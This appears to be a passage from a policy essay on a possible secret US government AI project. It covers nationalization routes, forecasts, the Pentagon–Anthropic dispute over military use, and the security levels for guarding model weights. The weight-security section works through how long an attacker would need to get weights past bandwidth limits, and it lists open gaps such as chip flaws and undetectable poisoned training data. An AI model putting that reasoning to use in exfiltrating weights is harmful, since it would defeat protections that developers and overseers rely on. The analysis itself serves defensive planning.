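If an agency buys access to a commercial model, its rivals can still use the same model. If the model runs on the seller's servers, the seller may also learn a lot about the agency, as Anthropic says it did about DeepSeek's researchers. The agency could avoid revealing this information by running its own copy.

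The government could try to buy a whole company, but it couldn't take over Anthropic just by buying shares on the stock market. When Anthropic goes public, its seven founders will control 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust will generally choose a majority of the directors. The government would need their agreement or a new law.

Under a contract, the company could keep selling its other models while a separate team built one for the government. If officials wanted the company to stop selling altogether, they would have to replace its income. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. A year at that rate comes to about $67 billion, roughly ten times the cost of the F-117 program, without adjusting for inflation.

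A company might refuse to join a secret project. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept contracts for national defense and control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests that the government could use these powers to take so much of the country's computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would have much of the effect of nationalizing the companies without buying them. A literal reading of the act seems to allow this, but people disagree about whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. A lawsuit by a company would also make it very hard to keep the project's existence secret, and researchers forced into the project could resign.

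Invention secrecy orders are much narrower. Under a 1951 law, the patent office can withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention if a defense agency finds that publication would harm national security. This applies even to inventions made without government money. But the process starts with a patent application, and a lab that keeps its training methods as trade secrets never has to apply, so the government couldn't use these orders to shut down a lab's ordinary research.

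A state laboratory would give officials the most control. They could vet everyone from the start, keep customers out and classify results as researchers produced them. At Epoch AI's cost figure for data centers, a 170-megawatt research cluster would cost around $5 billion, which Congress could easily afford. Keeping up with private companies year after year would be much harder. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, enough to build more than four gigawatts of data center capacity at the same cost, and it is only one of several frontier developers.

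A new laboratory would also begin without a frontier model or experienced staff. It could hire staff from the companies, but dozens of well-known researchers leaving for the same unnamed employer would attract attention.

### What eleven forecasters expected

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour online workshop about how likely a government project is. Eleven of the 26 people invited took part, six of them professional forecasters and five of them experts on American AI policy. Some of the experts had worked at the Department of Defense, the CIA or a national laboratory.

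The organizers needed a milestone that someone could in principle check, so they chose an AI system that makes research on better algorithms and model designs ten times faster. To test this, one team would work for ten weeks without modern AI, another would work for one week with the system, and judges would compare the results without knowing which team had produced which.

Participants assumed that someone in the United States would build such a system by the end of 2035, then estimated the chance that a government-led project would do it first. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when development started and stopped and acquired the finished model. Close supervision of a private company wouldn't be enough.

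Each person made a forecast, read the others' forecasts and reasons, and looked at data on 35 earlier American technologies. After a discussion, they made final forecasts without having to agree. The participants' median estimates averaged 34%, with the forecasters averaging 28% and the policy experts 40%.

| Form of government project | Average probability |
|---|---|
| A consortium of several labs | 14% |
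| One private contractor | 9% |
| A government laboratory from start to finish | 4% |
| A company's project that the government takes over partway | 4% |
| A company that the government legally compels | 3% |

The historical data could support a higher or lower number. Governments led 78% of very expensive projects but only 23% of important past AI developments. A model that weighted the five groups of past technologies equally produced 59%. Participants' estimates were well below that, partly because they expected the government to prefer private development and struggle to get large budgets through Congress. They also thought AI might reach the milestone too fast for officials to respond. METR's later estimate of faster progress at Anthropic makes that worry more serious. But several participants thought competition with China could force the government to act.

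The discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Participants' average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%, so the 34% is a rough guide at best. Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, separately put the chance of a government project developing "transformative AI" at only 13%, though their forecast used a different milestone.

The 34% chance of a government-led project includes projects that Congress debates in public, so the chance of a secret one must be lower. If there was a government-led project, participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it. Multiplying the two averages gives about a 16% chance of a project under military or intelligence control, and such a project could still be public. Participants also thought the most likely form was a consortium, which would involve several companies whose customers and investors would notice the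 change.

### Where American policy stands

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that coordinates federal policy, not a laboratory. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). A week earlier, AI executives had signed a voluntary accord under which companies would largely police themselves.

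The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force agreed to commission the president's science advisers to study AI risks, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of the models. The task force didn't discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about break-ins, hacks and attempts to get around their models' safeguards.

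Under that system, officials would learn more about what happens inside the companies but would not control the models. On November 19 Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The task force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027.

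## What a classified military AI effort could protect

The US military already runs frontier AI on classified networks. It buys the models from commercial developers, whose engineers help adapt them to military work. A rival may be able to buy access to the original model and so learn a good deal about the adapted version without spying.

### Commercial models on classified networks

The military began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes for tasks ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

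The news site The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies and obtained more than 400 pages. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the military could give the companies test datasets based on its own tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would brief the military on how their models performed and where the technology was heading. One aim was to refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Company staff therefore hold some of the military's secrets.

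An amended OpenAI contract, dated February 27, 2026, lets OpenAI engineers work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American military operations. On May 1, the Pentagon signed agreements to put commercial models on its classified networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) counts seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, while DefenseScoop (2026) counts eight.

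The contracts' general terms became public about 14 months after the first signing, but the government blacked out most of the detail, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The missing parts include descriptions of work added in later versions and the entire section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's contract.

The government may also have released something by mistake. In one document, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", one that would rarely turn down a military request. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a government lawyer confirmed this was the signed contract, then told The Intercept hours later to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. Even if that is right, the public learned what the Pentagon had wanted.

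### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

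President Trump and Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. They told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Two courts have since reached different results. In August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim". But on September 25 an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that a 2018 procurement law let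 the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the court probably would.

The military depends on its AI suppliers, though less on any single one. A Pentagon staffer told Reuters that replacing Claude could take months, according to the technology news site DIGIT. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude to help identify targets in Iran despite Hegseth's ban. But OpenAI reportedly reached its own deal the day after Anthropic refused, and other companies followed. If the leading developers merged into one project, as Aschenbrenner expects, the Pentagon would have no alternative supplier.

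OpenAI also set limits. It said its agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, and that its security-cleared staff would work alongside officials (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*). Lockheed, by contrast, had no public policy on how the Air Force could fly the F-117. An AI company has a reputation and a commercial business to protect, so a disagreement with the military can quickly become public.

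### Eight things a project might hide

A classified effort would have several secrets, and some would last much longer than others. In the table, "sourced" means published evidence directly supports the judgment. "Inferred" means the judgment is an estimate from comparable cases, and the length of time given could be very wrong.

| Asset | Who could learn it, and how | How long it might stay secret | Sourced or inferred |
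|---|---|---|---|
| The effort's existence | Anyone, from announcements, contracts and lawsuits | The current effort is already public; a small separate project might stay hidden for years | Current effort sourced; separate project inferred |
| Computing scale | Rival states, from satellite images and chip orders | A large site, only until construction; a small one, perhaps for as long as it runs | Visibility sourced; times inferred |
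| General methods | Competitors and rival states, by hiring staff, spying or finding the same method | Usually months, sometimes years | Sourced for commercial AI; inferred for military AI |
| Model weights | A leading state's hackers and spies, from the least secure copy | Impossible to predict; the file may lose much of its value within a year | Vulnerability sourced; loss of value inferred |
| Military training data | Rival states, through insiders, contractors or allies | Years, perhaps decades | Routes partly sourced; times inferred |
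| Test results and known weaknesses | Rival states, through testers and engineers or by testing the commercial model | Months for weaknesses the two models share; years for others | Inferred |
| Links to sensors and weapons | Rival states, through engineers, suppliers or captured equipment | Years in peacetime, possibly only months in a war | Inferred |
| Plans for use | Rival states, through insiders or intercepted messages | Often until the operation, though outsiders may learn sooner that the military uses AI | Use becoming public sourced; the rest inferred |

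The military could probably hide a small adaptation project. Suppose a team trains a model the size of Llama 3.1 on another billion tokens of military text:

1. The 6 × N × D formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10⁹, or about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations.
2. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 100 H100 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁶.
3. The training takes about 61,000 seconds, or 17 hours.

Reinforcement learning would take longer, because the model has to make many attempts at each task. But even 100 times as much computing would occupy those chips for only ten weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a cluster of 100 chips almost impossible to recognize from outside. Running the finished model for thousands of soldiers would take far more chips, but the military could put them in data centers that rivals already know about without revealing what the chips are used for.

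A technique useful only for military data might stay secret longer than general methods. Few outsiders would be looking for a better way to train a model on submarine sonar, for example.

### What it takes to guard the weights

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies about protecting model weights. It then defined five security levels, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later adapted for insights:

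| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | One of the added protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights stay on servers and off staff laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies on ordinary operations | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
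| SL5 | The same agencies on their highest-priority operations | Stored weights sit on a completely isolated network |

The limit on data leaving the system relies on the size of the weights. Suppose the hardware lets out 100 kilobytes a second, enough for about 25,000 tokens of text a second. A thief with full control of the computers would still need 94 days to send out Llama 3.1's 810 gigabytes of weights, which gives the security team time to notice. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would do little to stop thieves and would hinder legitimate work.

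This defense may be weaker for an adapted model, because engineers can often store the adaptation as a separate file of changes that is 1% of the model's size or less. Sending out 1% of Llama's weights at the same speed would take less than a day. A thief could download the rest if the military had started from an open-weight model, but the changes to a closed model would be of little use without the original weights.

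RAND's experts agreed on most of the lower security levels but not on how to stop a leading state. Some thought SL3 protections would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top state's best operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on no more than a few dozen.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. A nonprofit task force that includes security staff from AI companies has since drafted a more detailed plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would keep the most sensitive weights in "enclaves", each confined to a single building. Large amounts of data could move between enclaves only on encrypted drives, which might rule out training a model across several sites.

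The draft standard leaves three serious problems unsolved:

- The security features of current AI chips fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some protections depend on the host computer's main processor, and commercial designs don't try to stop someone who physically attacks the chip.
- Private background checks may not be good enough, so companies may need government help to vet staff.
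- Nobody has a reliable way to detect training data that a skilled attacker has tampered with.

The task force hopes that by 2028 or 2029 a lab will be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. According to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, labs don't publicly state which level they have reached. But the target date suggests that none had reached SL5 when the task force published its draft in March 2026.

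Companies have little commercial reason to reach SL5 alone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that each extra layer of protection costs the company more, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of society. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, has proposed a national effort to reach SL5 (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*).

A military project would start with cleared staff, guarded buildings and isolated networks, but these protect only the military's own copy of a model's weights. If the company that developed the model keeps the same weights on a less secure commercial server, a thief will go there instead. A version trained and stored only on the classified network would avoid this problem.

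The military also has to use the model, sometimes in places with poor connections to home. It could keep the weights in one well-guarded building and send questions there, but a ship that lost its connection could no longer use the model. Putting a copy on the ship would solve that problem but give an enemy another place to steal the weights from.

### Data, weaknesses and connections

Military training data may be easier to keep secret than the general methods used to build the model. Commercial labs don't have years of classified radar recordings or intelligence reports, and their researchers can't work out the contents on their own, as they might a training method. Rivals could still get the data from an insider or from contractors who receive the military's test datasets.

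Secrets could also leak through allies. In October 2026 the Pentagon ordered a trial of an AI system for deciding how to classify information, partly to fix errors and delays in the existing process. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security warned that allies who received information faster might not protect it as well, and that an adversary could combine separately released pieces to work out something secret (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

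Training a model creates a similar problem inside the military. A model often gets better with more data, but if engineers train it on files from ten separate programs, a user cleared for one of them might draw out facts about the others. The military could train a separate model for each program, but each would have less data. Or it could restrict the combined model to the few people cleared for all ten programs, which would make it much less useful.

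Weaknesses may be harder to hide than data because the adapted model will probably share many of them with the commercial one. A rival could buy access to the commercial model and look for inputs that confuse it. That search would be less likely to reveal faults that come from the military's own data or equipment.

The companies also know about their models' weaknesses. Their contracts require them to forecast risks from their own future models so that the military can avoid surprises. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that independent experts should do the assessments. Secrecy would make independent assessment harder, since the government would have to clear any outside tester to see the military version.

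The links between a model and military equipment include the software that feeds sensor data to the model and the rules for passing its recommendations to a human or a weapon. Outsiders can't see any of this by using the commercial product. An enemy could learn some of it in a war by watching how American forces react or by recovering a downed drone.

The war with Iran showed that the military can keep some facts about its use of AI even from the supplier. Within weeks of the war's start, newspapers reported that the military was using Claude. But when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in the strike that killed about 120 children at an Iranian school, he didn't know.

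### When hiding a capability helps

Reagan's science adviser complained that a secret weapon deters nobody. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) examines when a state in a long peacetime rivalry should give up some secrecy for political gain. It concentrates on capabilities that depend on secrecy to work. For example, a way to disable the enemy's missiles through a software flaw may be useless once the enemy fixes the flaw, whereas a new tank is still useful after the enemy learns about it.

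Their answer depends on how unique the capability is and how well the rival could respond. A state loses less by revealing a capability it could replace. It should hide one the rival could easily counter, but has more reason to show one the rival would be slow or unable to counter.

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) gives one example of concealing a capability and one of revealing it. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a program called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military command systems. The Soviets could probably have fixed the flaws it exploited fairly easily, so the Americans had good reason to keep it secret. But in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet air defense messages to show that Moscow was lying. The Americans had other ways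 to listen, and changing their communications would have been slow and expensive for the Soviets.

The same test gives different answers for two of the assets in the table:

| | Links to sensors and weapons | Test results showing general hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Is it unique? | Largely, because it depends on American equipment and data | Not very, because several companies have strong models |
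| Could a rival respond? | Often cheaply, by using decoys or changing a radar signal | Slowly, because it would have to secure thousands of computer networks |
| Better choice | Hide it | Publish the overall result, but hide the specific flaws the model found |

These are inferences, and the second depends on the rival. A rival government that could use its own AI to repair its networks quickly would gain more from the warning, and it might also try to build a similar model. In *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, an exchange with Green and Long, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss the danger of technology spreading. That danger is serious for AI, because competitors learned from OpenAI's release of o1-preview that reasoning models were worth building.

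A state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Holmes (2020) recommends this in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article. The United States did this with stealth in the 1980s, and apparently fed the Soviets false details about how it worked. A government could publish a model's test score without disclosing its training data or weaknesses.

Green and Long's main evidence is a study of how the United States tracked Soviet submarines, a contest that lasted decades. AI changes much faster. A capability that is unique when officials decide to hide it may be for sale a few months later, and revealing it would then no longer impress anyone.

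### How long a secret adaptation stays ahead

A secret version of a commercial model may not stay valuable for long. The next commercial release may outperform it, and the best open-weight models are only months behind, so its technical lead could be shorter than a new employee's background check. A rival can download an open-weight model and adapt it with a small cluster and its own military data.

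To turn a better general model into a better military system, a rival would still need suitable data, working connections to its sensors and weapons, and people who knew when to trust the model's answers. The military can also keep its data and connections when it replaces the underlying model, so its system doesn't have to become obsolete when the model does.

The attempt to remove Claude gives some idea of how long this work takes. Pentagon staff expected the change to take months, even though the Pentagon already had the data, the networks and several other suppliers. A military building its first such system would probably need longer. This suggests a lead of a year or more, but not decades, and much of it would come from slow work that a rival has to do whether or not the American system is secret. China, for example, has its own sensors and weapons and doesn't need to copy American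 ones. It would gain more from learning where the American system fails.

Practice is the hardest part of a military AI effort to combine with secrecy. Holmes points out that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly because nobody has used it under realistic conditions. F-117 pilots had this problem when they could fly only at night. Even in classified war games, many players lack access to secret programs and have to assume that the weapons work. Green and Long report that one American war-gamer called such weapons "magic pixie dust". An AI system needs practice at least as much, because its users have to learn which mistakes it makes. But every unit that trains with it adds more people who know its weaknesses.
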